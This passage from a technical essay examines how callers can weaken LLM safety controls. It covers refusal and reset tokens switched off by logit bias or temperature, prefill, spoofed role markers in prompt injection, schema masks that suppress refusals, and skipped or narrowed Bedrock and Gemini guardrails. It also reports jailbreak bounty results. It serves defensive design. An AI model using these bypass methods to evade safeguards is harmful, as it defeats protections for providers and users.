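A developer can change how often the model refuses by adjusting the threshold, without retraining the model. This control is more precise when each category has its own refuse token. Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1 for two categories in which the model refused too rarely. Refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% in one and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other, while mistaken refusals of the 379 acceptable queries rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single refuse token for all categories, the same threshold raised mistaken refusals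 to 22.8%.

Jain and colleagues also tried a logit bias of 4 on the tokens for the same two categories, and it worked almost as well as the threshold. But a developer who can set this bias can also make it negative to reduce refusals. To see how far refusals could fall, the researchers switched the refuse tokens off entirely and tested on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe.

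| Llama 3 8B trained with | Full refusals of unsafe prompts | Full refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal tokens | 89.0% | 17.2% |
| One refuse token | 90.5% | 16.4% |
| One refuse token, switched off | 63.5% | 5.6% |
| Category tokens | 88.5% | 12.0% |
| Category tokens, switched off | 72.5% | 6.8% |

Suppressing the category tokens cut refusals of unsafe prompts by 16 percentage points, or 32 of the 200 prompts. Suppressing the single token cut them by 27 points. The model trained without refusal tokens refused about as often as the others but has no such token to suppress. Refusal tokens therefore make part of a model's refusal behaviour depend on tokens that a single setting can suppress.

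Most of the refusals remained, because the respond token makes an answer likely but doesn't force one. In the CoCoNot test, the model began 323 responses with the respond token but still refused in 46 of them. It began 1,048 with the refuse token but answered in 29 of them, often after saying it had no personal opinions.

*Refusal Tokens* presents this adjustability as a benefit, and it often is one for developers. A travel agency might want its chatbot to decline questions about visa rules that change every month, while a teacher might want a model that attempts every question. Both can get this by changing the setting, without a new model. The agency's customers can't change the setting if the agency's own server writes the requests.

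The benefit holds only while the intended party controls the setting. A provider that relies on the refuse token to stop dangerous answers has to keep the developer from changing the threshold or biasing the token. Jain and colleagues assume that users aren't malicious, and they write in their ethics statement that API users should not have access to the respond token. That rule would stop a caller from starting an answer with the respond token, but the provider would need a separate rule to stop a caller from putting a negative bias on the refuse token.

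Temperature can also change how often a model refuses. Suppose the refuse token has a probability of 0.95 and the respond token 0.05, so the odds are 19 to 1. If the server samples between them at a temperature of 2, the odds fall to the square root of 19, about 4.4 to 1, and the refuse token's probability falls to 0.81. A server avoids this if it compares the original probability with a fixed threshold instead of sampling the token.

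### A safety switch inside the model

A model can also encode the decision to help or refuse where a logit bias can't change it. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) added a safety bit halfway through the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. The bit is 1 for "help" and 0 for "refuse". A classifier inside the model normally sets it based on the prompt, but an operator can also set it by hand.

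To make the bit control the answer, Feng and colleagues trained the model on 9,000 ordinary prompts. Each prompt appeared twice, once with the bit set to 1 and a helpful answer, and once with the bit set to 0 and a refusal. Only the bit differs between the two inputs, so the model has to learn to follow it.

| XSTest result | Refused unsafe prompts | Answered safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.0% | 94.8% |
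| Bit set by the classifier | 99.5% | 32.8% |
| Bit fixed at 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Bit fixed at 1 | 39.0% | 95.2% |

With the bit fixed at 1, the model refused slightly fewer unsafe prompts than before the modification, so anyone who can set the bit can remove all the protection it added. Feng and colleagues say that setting it requires access to the model's internals, which they consider acceptable for research. They write that a deployed version "would require access controls on the safety bit interface".

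A caller who sends ordinary requests can't access the bit unless the API offers a field for it, but logit biases and temperature would still affect the refusal that follows. Feng and colleagues varied the prompts but not the sampling settings, so their results don't show how much changing those settings would weaken a refusal triggered by the bit.

The design isn't ready for use. The classifier refused most of the safe prompts, including a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The model's score on school maths problems fell from 36.1% to 24.0%. Feng and colleagues expect more varied training data to help with both problems. They haven't tested a larger model.

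### Tokens that take back an unsafe beginning

A refusal token comes before the answer, so it does nothing if the model detects a problem only after it has started writing. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to emit a reset token at that point and then write a new answer. The server returns only the text after the reset token.

Llama 3 8B trained to retract unsafe text with a reset token gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 test prompts, compared with 5.2% for a version trained on the same data without the token. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, the figures were 2.8% and 14.4%. Retraction therefore also prevented much of the increase in unsafe answers at a higher temperature.

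The reset token is as easy to bias as any other token, and Zhang and colleagues did so to reduce the delay that resets cause. The Llama model reset on about half the safety prompts, sometimes when its first attempt was fine, which delayed the first useful word by about a second on average. A bias of −5 removed most of the delay and kept a similar level of safety. At −20, the strongest bias they tried, the model was twice as unsafe as with no bias.

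If the rate started at 1.5%, doubling it gives 3%, still below the 5.2% of the model without a reset token. A bias of −20 divides a token's odds by nearly 500 million, so the model should almost never have reset. The remaining advantage probably came from the rest of the training, which also taught the model to prefer safe answers.

In their tests of deliberate attacks, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the server stops callers from writing the reset token in a prompt or biasing it. Their results therefore don't apply to a server that accepts a bias for every token ID.

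Resetting is wasteful when a long answer contains one bad sentence. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes returning to any earlier point instead. Its settings can turn off backtracking for a particular safety policy or change how often it happens. These settings can be useful or dangerous, depending on who can change them.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) reduced the amount of acceptable text lost in a correction. The model emits one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. If it has written 200 acceptable tokens of a film review and then a six-token insult, it can delete the insult and keep the rest. Against attacks that place harmful text in the middle of an answer, the share of unsafe results for Llama 3 8B fell from 81% to 3%. Operators can still adjust the probability of backtracking for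 each type of violation.

The model keeps generating, and a later step on the server removes the tokens from the output. As with banned phrases, streaming requires a small buffer. The server would also have to remove the deleted tokens from everything else it returns. For example, if a response included log probabilities for every generated token, the caller could read the insult there.

### Why templates and prefill affect safety

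A chat template places special markers around each message, and these are the model's main evidence of whether the developer, the user or the model itself wrote it.

Suppose the developer message for a hotel's chatbot says guests may have a 10% discount. If a guest writes that the discount is 90%, the model should treat this as the guest's claim. But if the guest can place the same sentence after the marker for developer messages, the model has little basis for distinguishing it from the developer's own text.

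A marker can get into the wrong place in two ways. A caller who can send a custom template can put any text in any role, though vLLM now disables this by default. An end user who controls only the text of a message might type the characters that spell a marker, and a server that doesn't guard against this would convert them into the marker itself.

A prefill is text that the caller places after the template's final marker, which opens the model's turn, so the model continues the text as if it had written it. Since a refusal depends so much on its opening, a prefill gives the caller considerable influence. In the reset-token tests, supplying a compliant opening raised the rate of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 85.0% for the Llama model without a reset token. With the same kind of opening, the version with the reset token gave unsafe answers in only 2.6% of cases, because it nearly always retracted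 the opening.

A provider that wants to keep prefill for legitimate uses, such as continuing an interrupted answer, can therefore train the model to recover from a bad opening instead of banning prefill, provided the caller can't suppress the recovery.

### Reserving the markers for the server

Much of the work on protecting role markers comes from research on prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an application passes to a model. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a CV telling the model to give it the top score. The employer's software is the caller, and the applicant controls only the CV text in the request.

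In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare this with a flaw in early telephone networks, which used a 2,600 Hz tone to signal that a caller had hung up and sent it over the same line as the voices. People could make free calls by imitating the tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Phone companies fixed the flaw by moving the signals to a separate channel.

StruQ makes a similar separation inside the token sequence:

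1. The application sends its instruction and the outside text as two separate inputs.
2. A program in front of the model removes any characters in the outside text that spell out a marker.
3. The program joins the two parts, using reserved tokens as markers.
4. The model, which has seen many examples with stray instructions in the outside text, follows only the instruction in its proper place.

StruQ runs its filter repeatedly until the text stops changing, because deleting a string can create a new copy of it. For example, removing "cat" from "cacatt" leaves "cat".

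The table shows how often injected instructions succeeded against Llama 7B.

| Type of injection | Ordinary training | StruQ |
|---|---|---|
| Text that copies the real markers | 96% | 0% |
| Text with slightly altered markers | up to 96% | up to 1% |
| Text refined by another language model | 97% | 9% |
| Text optimized with access to the model's internals | 97% | 58% |

The filter stops exact copies of the markers. Altered copies can get past it, but the trained model ignores them because they don't become reserved tokens. A filter alone would have been weak, since the ordinary model obeyed most of the altered markers. The last two rows show that with reserved markers, a cleverly worded instruction can still influence the model, even if its source isn't disguised.

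*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) improves on StruQ's training step. StruQ trains the model only on the right response to each example, while SecAlign also includes the response to the injected instruction and trains the model to prefer the right one. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the most effective optimized injections succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. However, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents newer attacks designed to break this kind of defence, so the 8% figure may not hold against a determined attacker.

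SecAlign also reduced task performance more than its first tests suggested. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, the model completed 45.9% of a set of web-browsing tasks, down from 62.2%. One reason was that the training examples always had the injected instruction at the end, so models learned to ignore whatever came last. When a user asked one such model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty answer. The revised method puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the outside text and trains on the model's own answers, which raised the score to 59.5%.

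All three defences depend on a trustworthy caller. StruQ's tests assume that an attacker can change the outside text but not the instruction or the format. Meta-SecAlign assumes that the application assigns the right role to each piece of text, and explicitly excludes malicious users. These methods can protect an employer from a dishonest applicant, but they can't protect a provider from a developer who puts harmful instructions in the trusted role, because the developer's instructions belong in that role.

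StruQ also doesn't suit ordinary chatbots. An application developer knows which text is a CV and which is an instruction, but chatbot users are unlikely to label every part of what they type.

### Output formats as masks chosen by the caller

Structured output can interfere with a refusal even when nobody intends it to. The server masks every token that would break the schema, so the model can't write a refusal that doesn't fit the format.

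Suppose a hiking app gives a model a short description of a mushroom, asks whether it is edible, and accepts only "poisonous" or "edible" as answers. The model would normally begin with "I", as in "I can't tell from this description". To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each possible answer as one token and uses invented logits.

| First token | Logit | Probability with free text | Probability with the schema |
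|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 6 | 94.7% | 0% |
| "poisonous" | 3 | 4.7% | 88.1% |
| "edible" | 1 | 0.6% | 11.9% |

Without the schema, the model declines to answer about 19 times in 20. With it, the model always gives a verdict, and it calls the mushroom edible about one time in eight. The probability of a verdict rises because the server rules out declining, which was the model's most likely response, not because the model has become more certain.

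The developer can fix this by adding "unsure" to the allowed answers. A provider can't rely on every developer to do so, and a caller who wants to prevent refusals would deliberately leave it out. A 2025 study found that output grammars, which are rules for the form of an answer, can weaken a model's refusals.

A format mask could also disable a refusal token. A JSON answer usually begins with a brace, so a server that masks everything else at that position would mask the refuse token too. To prevent this, the server would have to let the model choose between refusing and responding before applying the schema. The reset token needs a similar exception at every step. Neither exception weakens the format guarantee much, provided the server reports a refusal separately so that the application doesn't mistake it for data.

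### Watermarks as biases

A server can watermark a model's text by biasing the logits, which doesn't stop the model from writing anything. In a design Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023, the server uses a secret key and the preceding token to pick a new set of favoured tokens at each step, then adds a small bias to their logits. Software with the key can later count how many tokens in a text come from the favoured sets.

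Suppose the favoured tokens make up half the vocabulary and together have a probability of 0.5 at every step. A bias of 2 multiplies their odds by 7.4 and raises their probability to 0.88. A text of 100 tokens would then contain about 88 favoured tokens, compared with about 50 without a watermark. The standard deviation for unmarked text is 5, so the difference is 7.6 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Real text gives a weaker signal, because at many steps one token is so likely that a small bias has little effect.

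A caller's own bias affects the same logits as a watermark but is poorly suited to removing it. To cancel the signal exactly, the caller would have to subtract 2 from every favoured token, and those tokens are secret and change at each step. A fixed bias applies to a token whether or not it is currently favoured. A very large one, such as +100, outweighs the watermark but makes the model write the same token over and over. Moderate biases on many common words would weaken the signal wherever they determine which token is chosen, but would probably make the writing somewhat worse. If a server used one fixed set of favoured tokens, a caller who worked out the set could cancel the watermark's bias on as many of them as the API allowed the caller to adjust.

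Raising the temperature is a simpler way to weaken the watermark. If the server adds the watermark's bias before applying the temperature, a temperature of 2 halves the bias to 1. In the same example, the expected number of favoured tokens drops from 88 to 73, and the excess over unwatermarked text drops from 7.6 standard deviations to 4.6. The watermark would still be detectable in 100 tokens, but might go undetected in a shorter text.

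Published tests of watermarks have often involved changes to the finished text. In a second 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that their watermark was still detectable after people paraphrased the text, although detection required about 800 tokens on average. That test didn't cover callers who change the logits during generation.

### How the controls compare

The table includes token bans, stop sequences and ordinary refusals for comparison. The last column rates the evidence that someone with the access described can weaken or misuse the control.

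| Control | What it acts on | Who can reach it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ban in a request | A token's logit | Any caller | Strong: it follows from the softmax formula |
| Stop sequence in a request | The text, after generation | Any caller | Strong: server documentation describes it |
| Ordinary refusal | Mostly the first few tokens of the answer | Callers who can set the temperature, biases or a prefill | Moderate: several experiments, mainly on small open models |
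| Refusal token | One token before the answer | Callers who can bias or place the token | Moderate: Jain and colleagues switched it off in one 8B model |
| Reset token | One token during the answer | Callers who can bias the token | Moderate: Zhang and colleagues tested five bias settings on one 8B model |
| Safety bit | A value inside the model | Anyone with access to the model's internals | Limited: Feng and colleagues tested one 1B model |
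| Role markers | The tokens that show who is speaking | Callers who can change roles or templates, and end users if the server doesn't filter text | Strong for unfiltered text: the StruQ tests used two models and many types of injection |
| Control over the answer's opening | The first tokens of the answer | Callers on servers that accept a prefill | Strong for models without special training |
| Structured output | A mask at every step | Callers who can supply a schema | Limited: the masking is certain, but its effect on refusals depends on the model and the schema |
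| Watermark | The logits of a secret set of tokens | Callers can't reach the set, but their biases and temperature affect the same choice | Limited: the arithmetic is clear, but the tests described here changed only finished text |

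## Rules that keep safety settings out of the caller's hands

Callers can undo a control when the server lets the request decide something that the server should decide itself. Five rules prevent most of these failures:

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only listed request fields | An overlooked field gives callers a way around the control | A server removes "logit_bias" but passes on a newer field with the same effect |
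| Apply the server's value last | The caller's value overwrites the server's | A request for a temperature of 2 replaces the operator's 0.7 |
| Tie the policy to the caller's identity | Callers choose a looser policy for themselves | A request claims to come from the research department, and nobody checks |
| Keep a minimum that no setting can lower | A customer switches off every check | A developer sets all the filters to "off" after one false alarm |
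| Verify any state the caller sends back | Callers rewrite the record of earlier steps | A shopper edits the hidden price in an order form |

A list of accepted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones because providers keep adding fields, and an accepted list keeps each new field out until somebody has examined it. The same problem arises with whole APIs. According to the AWS security guide *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock*, customers who forbid particular actions need to watch for new APIs that their policies don't mention. For example, Amazon added an API called Converse that did much the same job as the existing InvokeModel.

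A request field that few developers would think of as a safety setting can still turn off safety checks. TrueFoundry's language model gateway doesn't run its output checks when a request sets "stream" to true, because the checks need the complete answer. Any caller can therefore skip them unless the operator fixes the field at false.

A server that applies its value last can still keep a caller's value if it is stricter. If the server caps the temperature at 1, a request for 0.3 can stay at 0.3, while a request for 2 becomes 1. This works for any setting with a clear order from strict to lax, but not for a logit bias, which callers can offset by biasing other tokens.

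### How Amazon made a guardrail compulsory

Amazon Bedrock sells access to models from several companies, and its customers can define a guardrail, a set of checks on prompts and answers. A guardrail can include word filters, forbidden topics, detection of personal data, and classifiers for categories such as hate and violence.

Originally, an Amazon Bedrock guardrail ran only if the request named it. According to AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the name goes in a header for InvokeModel and in the "guardrailConfig" field for Converse. The checks run on Amazon's servers, but a caller could skip them by leaving out the name, just as a caller can skip OpenAI's "moderation" check by omitting that field.

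A bank's security team might write a guardrail that removes account numbers from answers. If one of ten other teams building applications on Bedrock forgets the guardrail header, its application will still work normally, so the security team would have to read the application's code or logs to discover the mistake.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (March 2025) announced that administrators can require callers to use a particular guardrail. Every program calls Bedrock under an identity, such as a role, and access policies determine what that identity may do. Administrators can now add a condition to these policies that names the required guardrail. The caller still specifies a guardrail in the request, but Bedrock rejects the request if it doesn't match the one in the policy.

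Without such a condition, callers can still skip the guardrail. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes an automated check for policies that lack this condition.

The sample policies in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025) use one statement to allow model calls that name the right guardrail and another to deny calls that name a different one. The denial is needed because a role can have several policies. Another policy might allow all model calls, but an explicit denial overrides every permission.

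The samples also differ in which versions of a guardrail they accept. A numbered version can't change after someone creates it, so if the policy accepts any version, a caller could choose an early one with fewer filters. Requiring an exact version prevents this, although administrators then have to update the policy with each new release.

AWS also offers a broader rule that rejects any direct model call without a guardrail but accepts any guardrail. AWS left the choice open so that one rule can cover many accounts, and administrators can add narrower rules to individual accounts. Without those narrower rules, a developer with permission to create guardrails could satisfy the broad rule with one that blocks a single obscure word.

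The access condition also blocks some legitimate calls. Bedrock's agents and its document search service make several model calls on a user's behalf, and they break because Bedrock rejects the calls that have no guardrail. AWS recommends separate roles for these services. They then work, but the administrator has to control who can use the role without the condition.

### Enforcement across an organization

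Amazon made a stricter arrangement generally available on April 3, 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). An administrator names a guardrail in a central policy, and Bedrock applies it to model calls from every account the policy covers, whether or not the application names it. Administrators can also enforce a guardrail for a single account.

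An application can still add its own guardrail. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), Bedrock then applies the organization's, the account's and the application's guardrails together and uses the strictest setting. Teams can therefore add restrictions but not remove any. Suppose a publisher's central guardrail sets the violence filter to medium and blocks the word "bestseller", and the team behind a crime-writing tool sets its own violence filter to low and blocks a rival's name. The tool ends up with a medium filter and both terms blocked.

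This gives the publisher a minimum that its developers can't lower. The publisher's administrators can still change or remove the central policy whenever they like, so Amazon has no assurance that the publisher will keep that minimum in place.

### Who decides which text Bedrock inspects

A caller may be able to limit what even a compulsory guardrail inspects. A prompt often combines the developer's instructions, trusted documents and a question from the end user. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains how a developer can put tags around the question so that Bedrock checks only that part, which saves time and money. Bedrock checks the whole prompt if the request contains no tags, but any tags make it skip everything outside them.

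Tags are useful if the developer wants the check, but under the March 2025 condition, a caller who doesn't want it can leave part of the prompt untagged. AWS lists this as a known limitation and notes that Bedrock still checks the full answer.

End users who know the tag can also interfere with it by typing its closing half in the middle of their question, which leaves the rest of the text outside the tag. AWS therefore advises developers to put a new random string in the tag for every request. StruQ's reserved role markers address a similar problem.

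Organization-level policies have an "input_tags" setting that controls whether Bedrock follows the caller's tags. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples*, "honor" makes Bedrock check only the tagged text if a request contains tags, while "ignore" makes it check everything. AWS recommends "ignore" to stop accounts from getting around the guardrail, but the sample policy printed with that advice uses "honor". An administrator who copies the sample unchanged gets the weaker setting.

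The account-level console has clearer names for the options, "Comprehensive" and "Selective", according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. Administrators can choose between them separately for the developer's instructions and the user's prompt. Amazon calls Comprehensive the safer default for anyone who doesn't want to rely on callers to tag the right text.

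Bedrock's documents also describe several exceptions to enforcement:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The caller uses InvokeModel without input tags | The filter for prompt attacks doesn't run |
| The administrator excludes a model from enforcement | The enforced guardrail doesn't apply to that model |
| The administrator hasn't set up enforcement in a region | The guardrail doesn't apply in that region |
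| The model doesn't support guardrails, as with embedding models | The call fails |
| The guardrail includes automated reasoning, which checks answers with formal logic | Calls fail |
| The policy contains an invalid guardrail identifier | All Bedrock calls in the accounts it covers fail |

A call that succeeds without the safety check is more serious than one that fails, because somebody will notice the failure. Under account-level enforcement, a guardrail covers all models unless the administrator limits it, according to AWS's *AccountEnforcedGuardrailInferenceInputConfiguration*. If an administrator excludes a model, anyone who can choose that model can avoid the guardrail, so the access policy should restrict who can call it.

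AWS warns that, with InvokeModel, the prompt attack filter needs tags to identify the user's text. Leaving out the tags therefore turns off this filter, even though it widens most of the inspection.

An invalid identifier is the least clear case. According to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*, it makes every call in the target organization fail, but AWS also lists "non-enforcement of safeguards" as a consequence. Amazon recommends trying a policy on a few accounts first. That would reveal an outage at once, but to check that the guardrail is enforced, an administrator should also send a harmless test word that it is supposed to block.

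Enforcement ensures that the check runs, but the check can still miss harmful content. AWS claims that guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful content, so even at that best figure, about one harmful item in eight gets through.

### Google's fixed and adjustable filters

Bedrock's customers set their own minimum, whereas Google sets one for everybody. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists two filters that customers can't turn off in its Gemini models, one for child sexual abuse material and one for sensitive personal data. Customers can set their own thresholds for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content.

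For each of the four adjustable categories, Google calculates how likely an answer is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. It sorts both scores into negligible, low, medium and high. By default, the filter blocks the answer if either score reaches the customer's threshold.

Google's sample code, for example, tells a model to be "as mean as possible" and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In the sample result, the harassment filter gives the answer a likelihood of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, and rates both as medium. A threshold of low or medium blocks the answer, while a threshold of high lets it through. This looks like a false alarm, since the insults aren't aimed at a person.

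Since Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adjustable filters have been off by default, although a list further down the same page gives medium as the default, so a developer who needs a particular threshold should set it explicitly. Google says it designed its newer models to respond safely without filters.

There is a good case for adjustable thresholds. Google Cloud acknowledges that its filters sometimes block harmless content, and some professions deal with disturbing material every day. A hospital pharmacist may need to know what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, and a lawyer may need a summary of witness statements about an assault. If a moderation team asks a model why a comment breaks the rules, a harassment filter could block the answer because it quotes the comment. A homework helper for children needs much stricter limits, so no single threshold would suit all of these uses.

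The argument against letting callers set the threshold is that it is a request field, so Google's server receives the same setting from a hospital as from somebody pretending to be one. Honest developers may also loosen the filters more than they need to, because after a false alarm about harassment, turning off all four filters for the whole application is quicker than adjusting one filter for one page.

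Tying thresholds to identity would meet much of this objection. A provider could let a verified hospital weaken the filter for dangerous content and still require stronger filtering for everyone else. Google restricts one setting, "BLOCK_NONE", which stops the blocking but still returns the scores. The restriction doesn't appear to prevent much, because Google describes no such restriction on "OFF", which also stops the blocking.

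A fixed filter makes most sense where the harm is severe and legitimate uses are rare. Child sexual abuse material clearly meets this test. Personal data is a less clear case, since a payroll office might have a good reason to put an employee's tax number in a letter. Some protection remains in the adjustable categories even with every filter off, because the filters act on the text and don't change how Google trained the model.

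### Checking what the caller sends back

Many chat APIs require the caller to send the earlier conversation with each new request, so the caller can edit that history. Online shoppers can similarly edit a price that a store's web page keeps in a hidden form field.

Claude Opus 5 can reason before it answers, and its reasoning arrives in "thinking blocks". If the model requests a train timetable, the developer's program looks it up and sends back the result together with the model's earlier message. Anthropic's server checks the thinking blocks in that message and returns an error if any have been edited, reordered or dropped, even when their visible text is empty, as it is by default.

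Each block comes with a signature. A digital signature is a code calculated from data with a secret key, so anyone who changes the data without the key can't produce a matching code. The online shop could sign the price in its order form. If a shopper changed the price from $40 to $4, the signature would no longer match and the shop would refuse the order. A shop with a database can look up the price instead, but signatures suit a server that doesn't keep its own copy.

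A valid signature doesn't prove that the data belongs in the current request. A shopper could reuse a signed price of $20 from last year's sale, so the shop would need to sign the date or the order number together with the price.

Without a check on thinking blocks, a caller could write false reasoning and pass it off as the model's own, which would work rather like a prefill. Anthropic doesn't give safety as the reason for this rule or for removing the sampling settings.

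The server also rechecks certain settings on every request. Callers can't turn off thinking in Claude Opus 5 at the two highest effort levels, even if the server accepted earlier requests in the same conversation. If the server checked only the first request, a caller could start with permitted settings and switch to prohibited ones later.

### Rejecting a field or ignoring it

A server can handle an unsupported field by returning an error or by ignoring the field. Callers of Claude Opus 4.7 may encounter both. Anthropic's API rejects requests that set a temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies, silently ignores the setting and returns a normal answer.

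Neither response lets the caller change the temperature, so both are equally secure against someone trying to weaken a refusal. But ignoring the field keeps old programs working and lets developers switch between models without rewriting each request.

However, developers also use these fields to protect their users. If an API ignores a setting, that protection can fail without anyone noticing, as with the logit bias that may have stopped working. Returning an error instead lets developers find the problem during testing.

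An API can also start applying a field it used to ignore. OpenRouter ignored a field for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026. An application that was already sending the field could have started getting different answers that day without any change to its code.

For safety settings, rejecting the request is usually better. A server that has to keep old programs running could instead accept the request and return a warning with the values it used, but this depends on developers reading the warning.

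### One request through a gateway

The following example applies these rules to a public library with a chatbot that recommends books. Visitors log in, and the web page sends their requests to the library's gateway, a server that checks each request before forwarding it to the provider. One visitor edits the request in the browser:

```json
{
  "model": "example-model",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Recommend a book about owls for a six-year-old."}
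  ],
  "temperature": 1.8,
  "max_tokens": 4000,
  "stream": true,
  "user": "head-librarian",
  "logit_bias": {"1234": 5},
  "guardrail": "none"
}
```

The gateway treats the fields as follows:

| Field | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| model | Keeps it | Visitors may use this model |
| messages | Keeps the question and adds the library's instructions | Visitors may write user messages but no others |
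| temperature | Replaces 1.8 with 1 | The library's maximum is 1 |
| max_tokens | Replaces 4000 with 500 | A recommendation doesn't need more |
| stream | Replaces true with false | The output check needs the whole answer |
| user | Replaces "head-librarian" with the visitor's account number | The gateway takes the identity from the login |
| logit_bias | Refuses it | It isn't on the list of accepted fields |
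| guardrail | Refuses it | The library chooses the guardrail |

The gateway doesn't forward the request because of the last two fields, and it returns an error naming both. It also records the attempt, since the library's own web page never sends these fields. If the visitor removes them and tries again, the gateway makes the four replacements, forwards the request, and returns the answer with the values it used.

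The gateway program agentgateway takes its Bedrock guardrails from its own configuration, where the operator can set one for requests and another for responses. By default, it rejects flagged content. In "audit" mode, it only records the verdict and forwards the content unchanged, so an operator who used this mode for a trial would have to switch it off afterward to block flagged content.

A gateway protects only the requests that pass through it. The provider key should stay on the gateway, because if the library put it in the web page, a visitor could copy it and call the provider directly. On Bedrock, a company can also forbid direct calls to models. One sample policy from AWS lets a role reach models only through a chosen agent, which an administrator can set up with a guardrail. This works only if the role can't change the agent's settings.

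The library's staff can still change any of these rules, so the gateway restrains visitors but gives the provider no assurance about the library.

### What callers can still do without the fields

Removing fields reduces the caller's control over the answer but doesn't end it. The visitor who can't bias the token for "barn" can still ask for a book about barn owls, which will probably have a stronger effect. Plain-language requests can influence style, length, format and vocabulary, though less precisely than a field would.

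A caller can also resend the same question until an unlikely answer appears, as the experiments on refusals showed. A gateway that identifies its callers can limit how often they resend a question, but the limit has to be high enough for people who only want another suggestion.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* that callers can influence decoding even through interfaces that return only text. A provider that removes every sampling field from its API therefore still needs safety training and checks on the finished answer.

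## Tests of checks that run on the server

A check on the answer itself doesn't depend on the caller's sampling settings, because it evaluates the text, not how the server picked the tokens.

Suppose the book club replaces its stop sequence with a spoiler classifier. The classifier labels "The murderer was the gardener" the same way whether the model wrote it at a temperature of 0 or 2, with or without a logit bias.

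A caller's settings still affect how many spoilers get through. If 2% of answers contain a spoiler and the classifier catches 95% of those, 0.1% of all answers reveal the ending to a member. If the settings raise the 2% to 20%, that share rises to 1%. The classifier might also miss more spoilers when a high temperature makes the wording odd.

The check needs all the text the caller receives. Besides the answer, that can include reasoning, tool-call arguments and the alternative tokens listed with log probabilities. The check also needs context, because "the man who grew the roses" is a spoiler only if the question was who did it. The server has to run the check on every request, whereas OpenAI's "moderation" field is optional.

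### Scoring an answer while it streams

Checking only finished answers would mean holding back all the text until the end. A streaming classifier works during generation instead:

1. It reads the text so far and estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful.
2. The server compares this score with a threshold.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the server stops generating and sends nothing more. Otherwise, the model writes the next token and the process repeats.

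With a threshold of 0.8 and invented scores, the book club's check might run like this:

| Text so far | Score | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| "The murderer was" | 0.35 | Continues |
| "The murderer was the" | 0.45 | Continues |
| "The murderer was the gardener" | 0.93 | Stops before sending " gardener" |

The stop sequence "Pemberton" did not stop an answer that mentioned the gardener. The classifier does stop it, but the member still reads the start of the sentence. A threshold of 0.4 would stop the answer one word earlier, but would also cut off "The murderer was the last person to arrive".

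The server can hold each token until the classifier has scored it, which adds a small delay. If the check instead runs in parallel and falls behind, some harmful text may reach the reader first. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for language models, OpenAI sometimes runs its slower Safety Reasoner in parallel to keep responses fast.

Long answers give a streaming classifier many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one token in 100,000 and its errors were independent, it would cut off about 1% of harmless answers of 1,000 tokens. Averaging the score over neighbouring tokens prevents one stray high score from ending the answer.

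A classifier that scores each token is hard to train because the labels describe whole answers. Suppose it should flag answers that reveal a murderer, and two answers begin "The murderer was the" but only one goes on to name the gardener. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning towards 0.5, although those words don't reveal the murderer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving most weight to the tokens where the classifier is most confident of harm. The shared beginning then has little effect on training, and a confident false alarm in a harmless answer is penalized heavily.

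### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models use this list to write training examples for the classifiers, so Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list and retraining. In the original design, one classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer as it streams.

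Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two versions. The results that people usually quote together come from different ones:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers based on | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Tested by | People, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more | Software that generated thousands of attempts |
| Result | No report answered all ten test questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model | Blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers |
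| Refusals of ordinary use | About 44% of traffic on Claude.ai | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. About 183 active participants submitted 113 reports. In nine of these, the model answered more than six questions with half the detail of an unrestricted model. It did not answer more than five with full detail in any report.

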